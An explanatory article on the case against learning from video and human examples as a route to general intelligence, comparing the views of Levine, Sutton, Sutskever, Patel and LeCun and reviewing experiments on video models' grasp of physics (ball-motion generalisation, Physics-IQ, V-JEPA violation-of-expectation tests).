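# Learning from video and human examples: the objections from generalisation and data efficiency

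## What is the case against learning from video and human examples?

Learning from video and human examples is a family of machine learning methods. In machine learning, engineers adjust a program, called a model, to data instead of writing out its rules. The methods in this family use data that people have produced, such as books, web pages, videos of people and places, and logs of someone steering a car or a robot arm. Today's chatbots and video generators were first trained on such data, as were many of the robots that can now fold a shirt.

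Several prominent researchers regard learning from video and human examples as a weak route to general intelligence, by which they mean something like the ability to learn and do whatever a person can. Their objections concern different things, and some of these researchers flatly disagree with one another.

### Four ways to learn tennis

Sergey Levine, a Berkeley roboticist and co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, gave an example in *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Someone spends a year watching recordings of sport and finds out only afterwards that the job is to play tennis. Someone who knew the job beforehand would have known what to look for. The question is what a machine in the viewer's place could learn from.

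It could learn from text. Engineers feed a language model every match report and coaching manual they can find, along with most of the rest of the internet. At each point in the text, the model gives a probability to every word that might come next, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the word the writer used more probable. This is pretraining, the first and largest training stage, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of recorded data. Ilya Sutskever, who worked at Google and OpenAI before starting Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that pretraining is appealing because there is a great deal of data and nobody has to think hard about what to include.

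A model could learn from video by predicting frames, as language models predict words. Yang, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, point out that text and video are both abundant online and both suit this kind of prediction, and they argue that video holds physical information that is difficult to put into language. But a tennis broadcast, for example, is action-free video, meaning that it shows what happened without recording the commands or movements that caused it. Viewers see the ball leave the racket, but the file contains no record of the player's grip or the turn of the wrist. Engineers have two main ways to supply the missing action information. An inverse dynamics model infers which action someone took from the frames before and after it. A latent action is a compact code, learned without labels, that represents whatever changed between two frames, whether that was a forehand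 or a camera pan.

Much of the hope for video rests on learning a world model, which predicts how a situation will change, ideally given an action. Predicting the effect of an action is the difficult part. A model trained on broadcast matches may continue a rally plausibly but still be unable to predict where the ball would have gone if the player had swung a moment later.

A third source is a coach. If the coach wears sensors while playing, the result is a demonstration, a recording of someone doing a task together with the actions taken. Imitation learning means learning to act by copying recorded behaviour, with no reward for the outcome. Its simplest form is behaviour cloning, the supervised prediction of the demonstrator's action from the situation ("supervised" because each example comes with its correct answer). Write $s$ for the situation on court, $a$ for the stroke the coach played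 in it, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ for the probability the model gives to that stroke. Behaviour cloning adjusts the model to make the average of

$$\log \pi(a \mid s)$$

over all the recorded strokes as high as possible.

Or the machine could simply play. Reinforcement learning is learning by trying actions and adjusting to the reward that follows, where the reward is a number, say 1 for a point won and 0 for a point lost. Over a match of $T$ strokes, the quantity to raise is

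$$\mathbb{E}[r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T],$$

the total reward the machine can expect when it plays its own strokes.

The reward appears only in the reinforcement formula, and the coach only in the cloning formula. If $s$ is the text so far and $a$ is the next word, the cloning formula becomes the objective of language pretraining. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, was therefore describing the method literally when he told Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, that language models learn from "here's a situation, and here's what a person did".

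In practice engineers mix these sources. A machine that starts by swinging at random will hardly ever win a point, so it has little reward to learn from. A few thousand of the coach's strokes would give it a prior, which is what a learner brings to a task before it sees any data from that task. Patel put this to Sutton as the standard defence of imitation, saying that it gets a model to the stage where some of its attempts succeed and reinforcement learning can take over. Sutskever said that companies now use more computing for reinforcement learning than for pretraining, though this is hearsay from posts he had seen on Twitter. If this is roughly right, "today's AI learns by copying people" describes how models begin better than it describes where the computing goes.

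### Four separate complaints

The objection to video is that it carries too little usable information. A broadcast tennis match is an enormous file, but most of it records grass, crowd and shadow. If this is right, the problem is limited to video, and a machine might still learn very well from other records. Fifty of the coach's strokes, recorded by instruments and each marked with whether it won the point, could be enough to make the machine a decent player on any court.

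The objection to imitation is that it copies behaviour without testing what works. If a tennis coach habitually tries drop shots on big points and loses them, a machine trained to imitate the coach learns that habit too, because the training formula doesn't take into account whether the point was lost. This could happen even if the recordings were excellent, the machine needed very few of them, and it reproduced the coach's game faithfully on surfaces it had never played on.

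A different objection to pretraining is that it has poor sample efficiency, meaning that it needs too much data to reach a given level of skill. A machine might need the records of a million matches to play as well as a child does after one summer. The records may be informative, the machine may check its strokes against the score, and once trained it may play well against anybody. The objection is mainly to how much data it needed to get there.

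Another objection is that the trained model generalises poorly, meaning that it performs badly on cases that differ from its training data. Distribution shift, a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those it meets in use, tests generalisation. For example, a tennis-playing machine trained only on hard courts might have to play on clay. It could master hard courts in an afternoon, learning from its own points as well as a coach's strokes, and still play badly on clay. Poor generalisation is therefore a separate objection from wasting data or failing to test what works.

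Any one of the four complaints can be true while the other three are false, but they may still share a cause. In the conversation with Sutskever, Patel asked why models need so much more data than people, and separately why it is so hard to teach a model what one wants, whatever the amount of data. He then added that the two questions might be related.

Separating these objections matters most when considering remedies. Reinforcement learning answers the complaint about imitation, because it trains models on a score, but it does much less about data inefficiency. Patel's essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* describes a common reward-based training method in which the model makes hundreds to thousands of attempts at each task, where a student might do a textbook problem once or twice. Rewards may even make models narrower. Sutskever suggested that reinforcement learning could be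 making models "a little too single-minded and narrowly focused", though this was one of two possible explanations he offered for their odd mistakes, and he cited no experiment for it. Still, anyone who believes that models generalise badly because they copy people has to explain why training with rewards has not obviously fixed the problem.

### What "weak" can mean

A critic who calls learning from video and human examples weak may mean that it can never produce certain abilities. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist and now the founder of AMI, has made a similar claim about language models. The News's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* quotes him as saying that their progress in writing code is real but is "not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all". This is the strongest version of the objection and the hardest to establish,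 because a failure in today's model might disappear in the next one. The critic needs to explain why no amount of such data could supply the missing ability.

Another reading of the objection is that learning from human examples can reach human level but not exceed it. Sutton's speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026 leans toward this reading. According to the Chinese-language account by 金 (2026), *强化学习之父：静态数据模式已达天花板，下一代AI路线靠经验*, he said that training on human data transfers knowledge from people to machines, has now reached its limit, and cannot generate new knowledge. A machine that played exactly as well as the coach it learned from would refute the claim that imitation never reaches human level, but not the claim that it can't go further. Refuting that would take a machine that learned only from coaches and then beat them all.

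The critic may instead mean that learning this way works but costs too much. *The data black hole at the center of AI* accepts that the method is wasteful but questions whether this matters. No person could live long enough to study as much data as these models do, but a company can train a model once and spread the expense over billions of uses. Whether the cost is excessive therefore depends on what the skill is worth, and a wasteful method can be a good investment. But Sutskever pointed out that the supply of pretraining data is finite. If a skill needs ten times as many recordings as exist, and nobody can make more, then a model can't learn that skill this way, however much a company spends.

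The same person can move between these readings. Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026) reported that at a conference in June 2026, LeCun allowed that better language models could be one path but called it "kind of a slow way", which is a complaint about efficiency. In July, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* (2026), he was again arguing that language models will not get to real intelligence. A measurement of how much data models need could support his June remark but could not by itself support the July one.

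"Route" could also mean either the whole path or only its first stage. Patel defends imitation only as a first stage. Sutton objects even to that, partly on the grounds that starting from human knowledge has turned out badly in the past, though he granted in their interview that it need not be harmful in principle.

### Who holds what

Sutton argues that copying people gives a machine no goal, and so no standard for a right action. He thinks machines should learn from the consequences of what they do. Levine thinks that predicting video as an end in itself spreads effort over too much detail, but that having a task will focus a robot on the details that matter. In 2025, his median guess was that robots able to run a household were five years away. Sutskever thinks that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and that people prove something better is possible. Patel objects to how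 much data training requires. He estimates that frontier models see close to a million times as many words as a person does while growing up, though he expects such inefficient training to succeed anyway for many kinds of office work. LeCun rejects text as the main source of training data and wants machines to learn from video, as long as they predict an abstract summary of the scene rather than individual pixels.

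Four of the five have companies built around their answers. Sutton's is the newest. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he left John Carmack's firm Keen to build AI that learns in real time. These commercial interests don't make any of them wrong, but they are a reason to give experiments more weight than interviews. Sutskever's remedy can't be assessed for now, because he told Patel that he was not free to discuss it. The positions also shift. According to the billing for his interview with Patel, Sutton thinks language models are "a dead end", but according to the episode summary of Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he says they represent roughly a quarter of intelligence.

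The critics disagree with one another, most clearly about video. LeCun's whole programme depends on video being a rich source. Sutton objects to learning from records of what people did, but he told Patel that someone building a model of the world can at least check each prediction against what happens next. By that standard, predicting film of a tennis match looks more defensible than predicting the commentary. Levine and LeCun agree that predicting every detail of a scene is hopeless, but they draw nearly opposite conclusions about text. Levine thinks text has been so productive because people have already reduced it to the things they care about. LeCun sees that reduction as a flaw, since most of the physical world was never written down.

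## Why might video teach a machine less than text does?

Levine told Patel that the idea of building intelligent systems by predicting video is older than the idea of doing it by predicting text, yet text produced useful systems first. By 2025 video generators could make impressive clips, but he thought this skill hadn't given them an understanding of the world that people could use for anything except making more clips. Next-word prediction, in his view, clearly had given language models a more widely useful understanding. He gave one explanation for this difference in the interview and a rather different one in an essay.

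### Too much to predict

Levine asked Patel to imagine pointing a camera out of the building at clouds, water, cars and people, and having a machine predict everything that will happen next. The machine could study how people behave in crowds to predict the pedestrians, or it could study the water molecules and ice particles in the clouds. Either would improve its predictions, but a person could spend decades studying the clouds without ever getting to the pedestrians.

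For illustration, suppose that sky fills a million of the roughly two million pixels in a high-definition frame, one pedestrian fills five thousand, and the model starts out equally bad at predicting every pixel. If the training procedure adds up the error over the whole frame, getting 1% better at the sky removes ten thousand pixels' worth of error, while predicting the pedestrian perfectly removes only five thousand. Because training aims to lower the total error, a model of limited size may use much of its capacity on sky.

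Someone describing the same view might write that a man stepped off the kerb without looking, and leave out the clouds. A model trained on that sentence doesn't have to work out for itself which details matter, and Levine thinks this is why models have learned more from text than from video.

Levine argued this without citing an experiment on how a video model divides its capacity between sky and people. Text also contains unimportant detail. A language model uses some of its capacity to predict whether a writer will choose "big" or "large". Computing requirements could also explain part of the gap, since a minute of video takes far more computation to process than a sentence about what happened in it.

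Levine expects robots to waste less, because a task will focus their perception. He pointed to psychology experiments in which people fail to see things in plain view that don't matter to their task. In the best-known of these, which Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris published in 1999, about half of the viewers counting basketball passes in a film missed a person in a gorilla suit walking through the game.

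His tennis example makes the same point about learning. A viewer who hasn't been told what the task is has no reason to attend to the server's feet more than to the crowd. With the invented numbers, a task changes how much each pixel counts, so a ball that fills a few dozen pixels can count for more than the million pixels of sky.

Levine said that having a purpose doesn't solve the problem by itself. His evidence was that adding web data to a robot's training helps it generalise. The observation is real, but it doesn't show that purpose is why the data helps. To test that, engineers would have to train two similar models on the same footage, give only one of them a task, and compare what each learned.

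### Text as a copy of human thinking

In the paragraphs that the online commenter latentnumber quoted, Levine's essay *Language Models in Plato's Cave* (2025) starts from the tempting inference that the human mind may learn by a procedure similar to the one language models use. That procedure is simple and produces abilities that resemble the mind's, and scientists tend to trust a theory that is both simple and powerful.

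Levine also suggests that language models may have got their abilities by observing the human mind through what people write and copying what it does, which he calls "an incredibly indirect process for scanning human brains". On this account, people had already done the hard part, turning years of experience into concepts, and the models copied some of those concepts without having to find the learning procedure that produced them. A video model has to get from raw experience to concepts by itself, and Levine thinks this is why video prediction had not produced the same results.

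If video models lag behind language models because they waste capacity on irrelevant details such as clouds, they should catch up once engineers find a way to make them ignore those details. But that won't be enough if language models are ahead because they copy reasoning that people have already put into words. A film of a street contains very little of anybody's reasoning about streets, unless somebody on the soundtrack is explaining it.

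Levine's copying hypothesis fits the slow progress of video models, but other hypotheses fit the success of language models just as well. The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* describes a popular hypothesis that next-word prediction leads a model to build its own model of the world, because language mirrors the structure of reality. Levine's hypothesis would gain support if language models did badly at whatever people know how to do but have never put into words. It would lose support if video models began to reason well without any text, and the evidence on video models has changed since 2025.

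*Beyond Language Modeling*, a paper by researchers at Meta and New York University, uses the same allegory of Plato's, about prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall, to argue for more video. The Decoder reports that the researchers call text a lossy compression of reality, meaning that it permanently discards information. Levine would agree that text discards information, but he thinks people have mostly discarded the right things.

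### Pixels and words inside the model

Patel said he had heard from Sander, a Google DeepMind researcher who works on video and audio models, that training a language model on images and video doesn't seem to make it much better at questions in text. Sander's explanation, as Patel relayed it, is that the model represents text at a high level of meaning, while an image is still just compressed pixels.

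The word "cup" is one symbol that covers every cup. A photograph of a cup typically enters a model as a grid of small patches, one showing part of the handle and another part of the tablecloth, and the model needs many steps of calculation to recognise the cup. What it learns about handles and tablecloths in the process is of little use for a sentence about cups.

*VLMs Read Aloud* (2026) reports a gap of this kind in vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. The experiments used writing inside images, so the content could be the same in both forms. The models recognised written evidence that they couldn't use in their answers, and they needed more pixels to use a piece of writing than to recognise it. The gap closed when the models reasoned first, because the reasoning put the answer into words. This is good evidence that these models find content in pixels harder to use.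 But Sander's claim was about training, and a model could have trouble using pictures of text and still have learned something from pictures.

The BabyLM Challenge, a research competition, tests the training claim more directly. It limits how much text a model may learn from, to bring the amount closer to what a child gets. With so little text, any help from pictures ought to be easy to see, and in 2024 the organisers added a track for models trained on matched text and images. According to *Loop Before You Leap* (2026), visual input has not reliably improved language performance under such limits and can even lower scores on grammar tests. The paper tested recurrence, in which a model applies the same layers repeatedly, and found that it didn't reliably narrow the gap between text-only and multimodal training. It also points out that the comparison is flawed, because a model that learns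 from images usually reads a lot of captions and so gets a different mix of language. The captions may explain some of the drop in grammar scores.

Weak transfer doesn't seem inevitable either. *Lexicon-Level Contrastive Visual-Grounding Improves Language Modeling* (2024) describes earlier findings that several vision-language models learned word meanings less efficiently than models trained on language alone. It then introduces a method that links images to the model's representations of individual words, which learned more efficiently than text-only training. If the difficulty is that models connect images and words at the wrong level, this kind of fix should work.

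Sander's explanation also faces a more general challenge. A team at MIT has proposed that vision models and language models are coming to organise the world in similar ways, because both learn from data that the same world produced. Quanta Magazine describes this as the Platonic representation hypothesis. One way to test it is to take a set of captioned pictures, find which pictures the vision model represents as most similar to a given one, find which captions the language model represents as most similar to that picture's caption, and count how often the results match.

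*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found a weakness in this test. In a small collection, two models can agree because there are few candidates. In a larger collection, a vision model given a picture of a car may pick another car photographed from the same angle, while a language model picks the same make of car in a different pose. The agreement may therefore hold for broad categories but not for finer ones, so Sander could still be right.

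Transfer from language to robotics looks much stronger than the reverse. The essay *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* observes that training on robot data has so far shown no transfer to other tasks, while robots have benefited greatly from models pretrained on language. For example, the robot model from Levine's company starts from Gemma, an open model from Google, and adds a component that produces movements.

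### How much a four-year-old has seen

LeCun's case for video begins with quantity. The slides that LeCun (2026) prepared for a lecture at Brown University in April give the latest written version of a calculation he has been making for years. A large language model trains on about $3 \times 10^{13}$ tokens, which are words or pieces of words, at 3 bytes each:

$$3 \times 10^{13} \times 3 = 0.9 \times 10^{14} \text{ bytes}.$$

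A person reading nine hours a day would need about 400,000 years to get through it. A child, meanwhile, is awake for about 16,000 hours in the first four years of life. Two million fibres in the optic nerves each carry about one byte a second, so the child takes in

$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2{,}000{,}000 \approx 1.15 \times 10^{14} \text{ bytes}$$

by eye. The child is ahead by a little over a quarter. At a conference in Paris that July LeCun claimed only a draw, and French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* quotes him as saying that a four-year-old "has seen as much training data as the biggest LLMs".

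LeCun used to give the child a much larger lead. Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, recorded an earlier version of the calculation that put the child 50 times ahead. LeCun then assumed ten bytes a second for each fibre. He has since cut that to one and raised his estimate of the text. The multiplication in the new version is correct and the waking hours are reasonable, but the figure for each fibre is a rough estimate, since LeCun could change it by a factor of ten.

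A more serious problem is that bytes measure the size of a recording, not how much anyone could learn from it. At LeCun's rate, a baby who lies awake in a cot for an hour looking at the ceiling takes in 7.2 billion bytes, as much as 2.4 billion tokens of text. At the reading speed on his slide, that much text would take more than thirty years to read.

Most of what reaches the eye is somewhat redundant, because each moment looks very much like the one before. Video compression relies on this redundancy. Uncompressed high-definition film takes up about 150 million bytes a second, but streaming services send a watchable version in less than one million, largely by storing what changes between frames. Text can be compressed too, but far less. Levine told Patel that his own robots' recordings are enormous in bytes but probably low in information, because successive time steps are so closely correlated.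 *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* goes further and calls the raw sensory bitrate "meaningless".

That may be too strong. According to Le's notes, LeCun replies that redundancy is precisely what makes self-supervised learning work. In this kind of learning, a model hides part of its data and learns to predict it from the rest. He is right that a model can't learn anything from data in which no part depends on any other, such as television static. But a film of a blank wall is almost pure redundancy, and a model can master it with the single rule that the next frame will look like the last one. Useful footage lies somewhere between these extremes, and we can't tell from a byte count how much of a child's 16,000 hours is useful.

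According to LeCun's slide, people upload 16,000 hours of video to YouTube every thirty minutes, which counts against quantity as the explanation. If the number of bytes were enough, half an hour of uploads could train a machine to grasp the physical world as well as a four-year-old. His own research group trained V-JEPA 2 on over a million hours of internet video, according to the paper's summary, quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*. That is more than sixty times the child's total, although at much lower resolution than an eye provides. Yet in July, The Next Web reported, LeCun was still saying that no machine can do what a house cat does. He would presumably answer that the data is sufficient and the methods aren't good enough yet. That position is coherent, but it means his calculation only establishes that there is plenty of video, which Levine never denied.

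Blind people are the hardest case for LeCun's calculation. By his count, a child blind from birth has received none of the $1.15 \times 10^{14}$ bytes. Yet *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) notes that blind children learn language largely without difficulty, although it also cites research that links visual grounding to faster language learning. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* argues that sensory bandwidth can't be critical because deaf and blind people often have normal fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, but it cites no study for this. It also describes deaf and blind people as much worse at language tasks, which is hard to reconcile with the BabyLM report's remark about blind children.

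The argument would be stronger still for deafblind people, but there is less evidence. Helen Keller earned a university degree and wrote books, but she could see and hear until she was nineteen months old. By LeCun's formula, she would have received up to two-fifths of the four-year-old's bytes by then. Few people are deafblind from birth, and the conditions that cause it often affect the brain too, so a group average would be hard to interpret.

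Blindness therefore counts strongly against the idea that intelligence needs a certain volume of visual data, but much less against LeCun's broader view. In an interview that HackerNoon reposted as *i'm a man i'm a man i'm a video man*, he said that most of what people know comes from "observation and interaction with the real world", and that nothing animals learn has to do with language. A blind child still touches things, listens, moves about and learns what happens as a result. A cat learns to jump onto a shelf without using language. These are good reasons to think that text isn't the only way to learn about the physical world, and neither depends on how much data the senses take in.

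### Predicting a summary instead of pixels

LeCun agrees with Levine about the clouds. He says anybody can predict that a dropped bottle will fall and perhaps splash, but nobody can predict every droplet, and he concludes that machines should stop trying to.

His technical complaint about predicting pixels concerns what a model does when it can't know the answer. A language model can list every possible next token and give each a probability. A video model can't list every possible next frame. Even a tiny grey picture, 64 pixels by 64 with 256 shades, has about $10^{9864}$ versions. A simple video predictor therefore produces a single guess, and training pushes that guess towards the smallest average error. Write $x$ for the frames so far and $y$ for the next frame. If the training procedure measures error by squaring the differences between pixels, the best single guess is

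$$\hat{y} = \mathbb{E}[\,y \mid x\,],$$

the average of all the frames that might follow. If a ball is equally likely to go left or right, the average frame has half a ghostly ball on each side. This is the blur that LeCun describes.

Modern video generators avoid the blur by generating one plausible future in sharp detail. LeCun still objects because the details are invented, and he told the Paris audience that "the very idea of a generative model does not work in the real world". The blur objection alone no longer justifies such a broad claim. But the worry about capacity still applies, because a generator has to learn what droplets look like to produce convincing ones.

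LeCun's alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network, the encoder $f$, turns the visible part of a video, $x$, into a list of numbers that serves as a summary. A second encoder $\bar{f}$, usually a slowly updated copy of the first, does the same for the hidden part, $y$. A predictor $p$ then tries to get from one summary to the other, and training reduces

$$\lVert p(f(x)) - \bar{f}(y) \rVert^2.$$

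This formula contains no pixels, so the model never has to generate an image. Every droplet a pixel predictor gets wrong adds to its loss, however long it trains. A JEPA can avoid this error by leaving the droplets out of its summary. In principle, this frees capacity for the parts of the scene it can predict from earlier frames, such as the falling bottle.

Because the encoder is free to leave things out, it could produce the same summary for every video. Its predictions would then be perfect, but the model would learn nothing. Researchers call this collapse and have to design the training to prevent it. One common way is to use a slowly updated copy of the encoder as the second encoder.

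Even when the safeguards work, the method only partly answers Levine, who wants a model to drop details that don't matter. The JEPA formula distinguishes details only by how predictable they are, and training encourages the model to drop those it can't predict. This favours keeping a cloud that drifts steadily across the sky, which is easy to predict but usually irrelevant. It also favours dropping whether a pedestrian will step off the kerb, which is hard to predict but matters a great deal.

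How much this matters depends on what the summaries contain, which only experiments can settle. LeCun's researchers first trained V-JEPA 2 on video without action data, then added a small amount of data from robots attempting tasks.

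## What do video models learn about the physical world?

A video model can have visual realism, correct physics or usable understanding without the other two. A generated clip of a wine glass falling off a table can look like real footage even though the glass bounces. A model that correctly shows the glass shattering may still be no help in deciding which shelf is safe for the glasses.

A model that gets the physics of a falling glass right may have learned a rule, or it may have trained on so many videos of falling glasses that it can reproduce something close. Either way, the model produces the same video on familiar scenes, so researchers test it on scenes that differ from the training footage in some known way.

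### Balls at unfamiliar speeds

In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) used a simulator to make their own videos, so that they knew exactly what their models were trained on. The short videos showed coloured balls obeying textbook mechanics. In each one, a ball rolled at constant speed, two balls collided, or a ball fell along a curve. For each kind of motion, they trained diffusion models from scratch on between 30,000 and 3 million videos. These models generate a video by starting from random noise and removing it step by step.

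In the test, a generator received the first three frames, which is enough to work out how fast a ball is going, and produced the rest. The researchers then measured the ball's speed in the generated frames. With $v_t$ for the measured velocity at frame $t$, $\hat{v}_t$ for the true one and $T$ for the number of usable frames, the error for a single ball is

$$e = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} \lvert v_t - \hat{v}_t \rvert.$$

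For a ball rolling at a speed within the training range, the best generator tested had an error of 0.012. That is almost perfect, since measuring the speed in a real video gives an error of 0.010. For balls with sizes and speeds outside the training range, its error was 0.427, about 35 times as large. More data didn't reliably help. A medium-sized generator had errors of 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 when trained on 30,000, 300,000 and 3 million videos, and a larger network did no better.

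A ball keeps its speed if nothing pushes it, and a model that had learned this law would do equally well at any speed. To find out what the generators had learned instead, Kang and colleagues trained a generator only on speeds of 1.0 to 1.25 and 3.75 to 4.0, then showed it a ball moving at a speed in between. In the video it generated, the ball's speed drifted towards one of the training speeds. When the researchers narrowed the gap between the two ranges, the generator got most of the speeds inside it right. Similarly, in collisions, the generator coped with an unseen pair of speeds if training examples surrounded it, but made large errors if the pair lay beyond them.

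In another test, Kang and colleagues trained the generator only on fast balls and then showed it slow ones. When every ball in training had rolled to the right, the slow ball also rolled right, but too fast. When the training videos included mirror images, the slow ball sometimes turned round after the opening frames and rolled left, which nothing in mechanics would make it do. They conclude that the generators imitate the closest training example instead of applying a general rule.

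"Closest" is imprecise here, because a ball moving right at 1.0 is much nearer in velocity to one moving right at 2.5 than to one moving left at 2.5. If the ball reversed because it resembled a training example, the resemblance must lie in how the network represents the frames. Some of the experiments hint at which features matter. After training on red balls and blue squares, a generator turned blue balls into squares and red squares into balls, without exception in 1,400 trials. By setting features against each other in this way, the researchers found that colour mattered most in finding a match, followed by size, speed and shape.

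The generators did much better with new combinations of familiar things. For this test, each video contained a red ball and four of eight kinds of object, such as jars, bars and sticks, which fell and knocked into each other. That allows 70 combinations, and the researchers kept ten for testing. People then judged whether the generated videos broke the laws of physics.

| Combinations in training | Implausible videos, familiar combinations | Implausible videos, new combinations |
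|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 2% | 10% |

The number of videos grew along with their variety, from 600,000 to 6 million, so the experiment can't fully separate their effects. But the first generator already handled the six combinations it was trained on well, which suggests that it needed more variety rather than more videos. The test is also more lenient than the one with the rolling balls, because a person watching jars topple could easily miss a speed that is 20% too high.

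The study used small networks that had seen only simple shapes. A person who predicts the path of an unusually fast ball has watched thousands of other things move, but these networks had no such experience. We therefore can't conclude from the study whether a model trained on a large part of the internet's video has learned inertia. It does show that a model can predict familiar footage almost perfectly without having learned the rule, and that adding more footage of the same narrow kind may not change that.

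### Dominoes and a rubber duck

In *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) tested video generators, including OpenAI's Sora and Runway's Gen 3, that had already learned from broad collections of video. For their test, Physics-IQ, they filmed 66 small experiments with solids, liquids, light, heat and magnets. In one, a rubber duck stands in the middle of a chain of dominoes, so only the dominoes before the duck should fall. They did each experiment twice and filmed it from three angles, which gives 396 eight-second videos. The generator gets the first three seconds of a video, or only the last frame of that opening, and has to produce the next five seconds. Most generators also get a description of the scene that doesn't give away the outcome.

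Scoring begins with the pixels where something moves. If $A$ is the set of moving pixels in the real video and $B$ the set in the generated one, the overlap is

$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

If two videos each have 100 moving pixels and share 50 of them, the overlap is 50 out of 150, or one third. One version of this measure counts only where things move, a second also counts when they move, and a third counts how much they move. A fourth measure compares the pixels' colours directly. Dominoes never fall exactly the same way twice, so the second take of each experiment sets the maximum score of 100, which means that the generated video is as close to the first take as the second take was.

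The best generator in early 2025, Google's VideoPoet, scored 29.5, and Sora came last with 10.0. The generators handled some events well, such as paint smearing across glass, and failed at others, such as a knife cutting a tangerine. In one experiment, someone lowers a burning match into a glass of water. In the video from Runway's generator, each individual frame looked good, but a candle appeared out of nowhere and the match lit it.

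To measure realism separately, Motamed and colleagues showed a language model pairs of real and generated videos and asked it to pick the generated one. For Sora's videos it was right 55.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Sora's videos were the most realistic by this measure, but its physics score was the lowest. Across all eight models, the researchers found no significant correlation between realism and physics, though eight models are too few to rule one out. Sora's physics score was also low partly because it often cut to a new camera angle when the instructions asked for a fixed one, which has little to do with physics. The match and the candle are better evidence that a video can be realistic and physically wrong.

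The scores have risen since then, and the test has turned out to have faults of its own. Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, went through the 198 videos that serve as the reference and found that 69 had unclear or wrong descriptions. In 59 they found movement that wasn't part of the experiment. They corrected both and changed the scoring so that every scene and every measure counts equally. For each scene the score is now

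$$\frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{E_{\text{real}}}{E_{\text{model}}} + \frac{O^{1}_{\text{model}}}{O^{1}_{\text{real}}} + \frac{O^{2}_{\text{model}}}{O^{2}_{\text{real}}} + \frac{O^{3}_{\text{model}}}{O^{3}_{\text{real}}}\right),$$

where $E$ is the error in the pixels, the three $O$s are the overlaps, "real" refers to the second take, and no fraction can count for more than 1. Six newer generators, each starting from a single frame and a carefully worded description, scored as follows out of 100.

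| Generator | Where | Where and when | Where and how much | Pixels | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine Video | 52.7 | 21.4 | 35.7 | 29.6 | 34.8 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 47.1 | 26.9 | 29.7 | 30.0 | 33.4 |
| Wan 2.2 | 51.1 | 20.5 | 28.5 | 28.9 | 32.2 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 40.4 | 22.0 | 24.6 | 29.5 | 29.1 |
| Sora 2 | 37.3 | 27.0 | 26.9 | 14.8 | 26.5 |
| P-Video | 38.6 | 16.4 | 22.9 | 23.3 | 25.3 |

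All six models are better at predicting where things move than at predicting where and when together. A model would produce this pattern if it could predict roughly which dominoes will fall but not how fast the fall spreads along the chain.

These figures aren't comparable with those from 2025 because the formula has changed. Under the old formula and descriptions, Wan 2.2 scored 35.4, while the best generator in early 2025 that started from a single frame scored 22.8. That looks like real progress, although Wan's score fell more than any other model's when Rädsch and colleagues removed the irrelevant movement. *Cosmos 3* (2026), the developer's own report, gives 43.8 for a larger model in the same family as Cosmos 3 Nano.

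Sora 2's results show why the scores should not be read too literally. In October 2025 it scored 42.8 in a single run under the old formula. In April 2026, with the same descriptions, it averaged 12.7 over four runs. Better descriptions, which mainly stopped the camera from moving, doubled the April score to 25.3, so a large part of the lost points had to do with following camera instructions rather than knowing how things fall. The model may also have got worse, since its maker can change it at any time.

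A physically possible video can also score lower on Physics-IQ because it differs from what the team filmed. The second take allows for small variations, but not for larger plausible ones, such as a ball rolling off the other side of the table. Human viewers seem to agree broadly with the ranking. In a study reported in a supplement to the published version (Motamed, 2026), each participant compared 20 pairs of generated videos, and their choices matched the ranking best where the models were far apart.

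### Noticing the impossible

LeCun's JEPA models predict summaries instead of images, so they can't produce a video to score. Researchers test them with violation of expectation, a method from the study of babies. A psychologist shows an infant two almost identical scenes, a possible one in which a ball rolls behind a screen and comes out the other side, and an impossible one in which it never comes out. If infants look longer at the impossible scene, psychologists infer that they expected the ball to go on existing.

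Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, tested V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2, on pairs of videos, one physically possible and one impossible. The model's "surprise" is the distance between the summary it predicts for the next frames and the summary it produces from the actual frames. An answer is correct if the surprise is greater for the impossible video, so guessing would score 50%. V-JEPA's training included neither the test videos nor the task of spotting impossible ones.

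V-JEPA identified the impossible video in 98% of the pairs in IntPhys, a set of simple computer-generated scenes. On two other datasets, GRASP and InfLevel, its accuracy was 66% and 62%. A model that predicted pixels did only slightly better than untrained networks, as did two language models that took video as input and answered in words.

The averages combine very different results for different principles. On IntPhys, a slightly smaller V-JEPA scored 85.7% on object permanence (things don't vanish when hidden) and 83.7% on shape constancy, while untrained networks scored about 51% on each. On GRASP, the model scored 98.1% on whether an object needs something to hold it up. But it did not do significantly better than untrained networks on collisions, on whether solid objects can pass through each other, or on whether things keep their colour. The researchers suspect that the model receives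 too few frames per second to track precise contacts between objects.

Garrido and colleagues report high scores on IntPhys for a model trained on 1,289 hours of instructional videos, and above-chance scores with only 128 hours, which is less than a week of continuous film. These figures count unique video, and training can repeat the same clips many times. Even so, the result counts against the view that video contains too little usable information to teach a machine that hidden objects still exist. The researchers also treat it as evidence against the theory that such knowledge has to be innate. It shows that one kind of network can learn some of this knowledge without hand-coded rules, but leaves open how babies acquire theirs.

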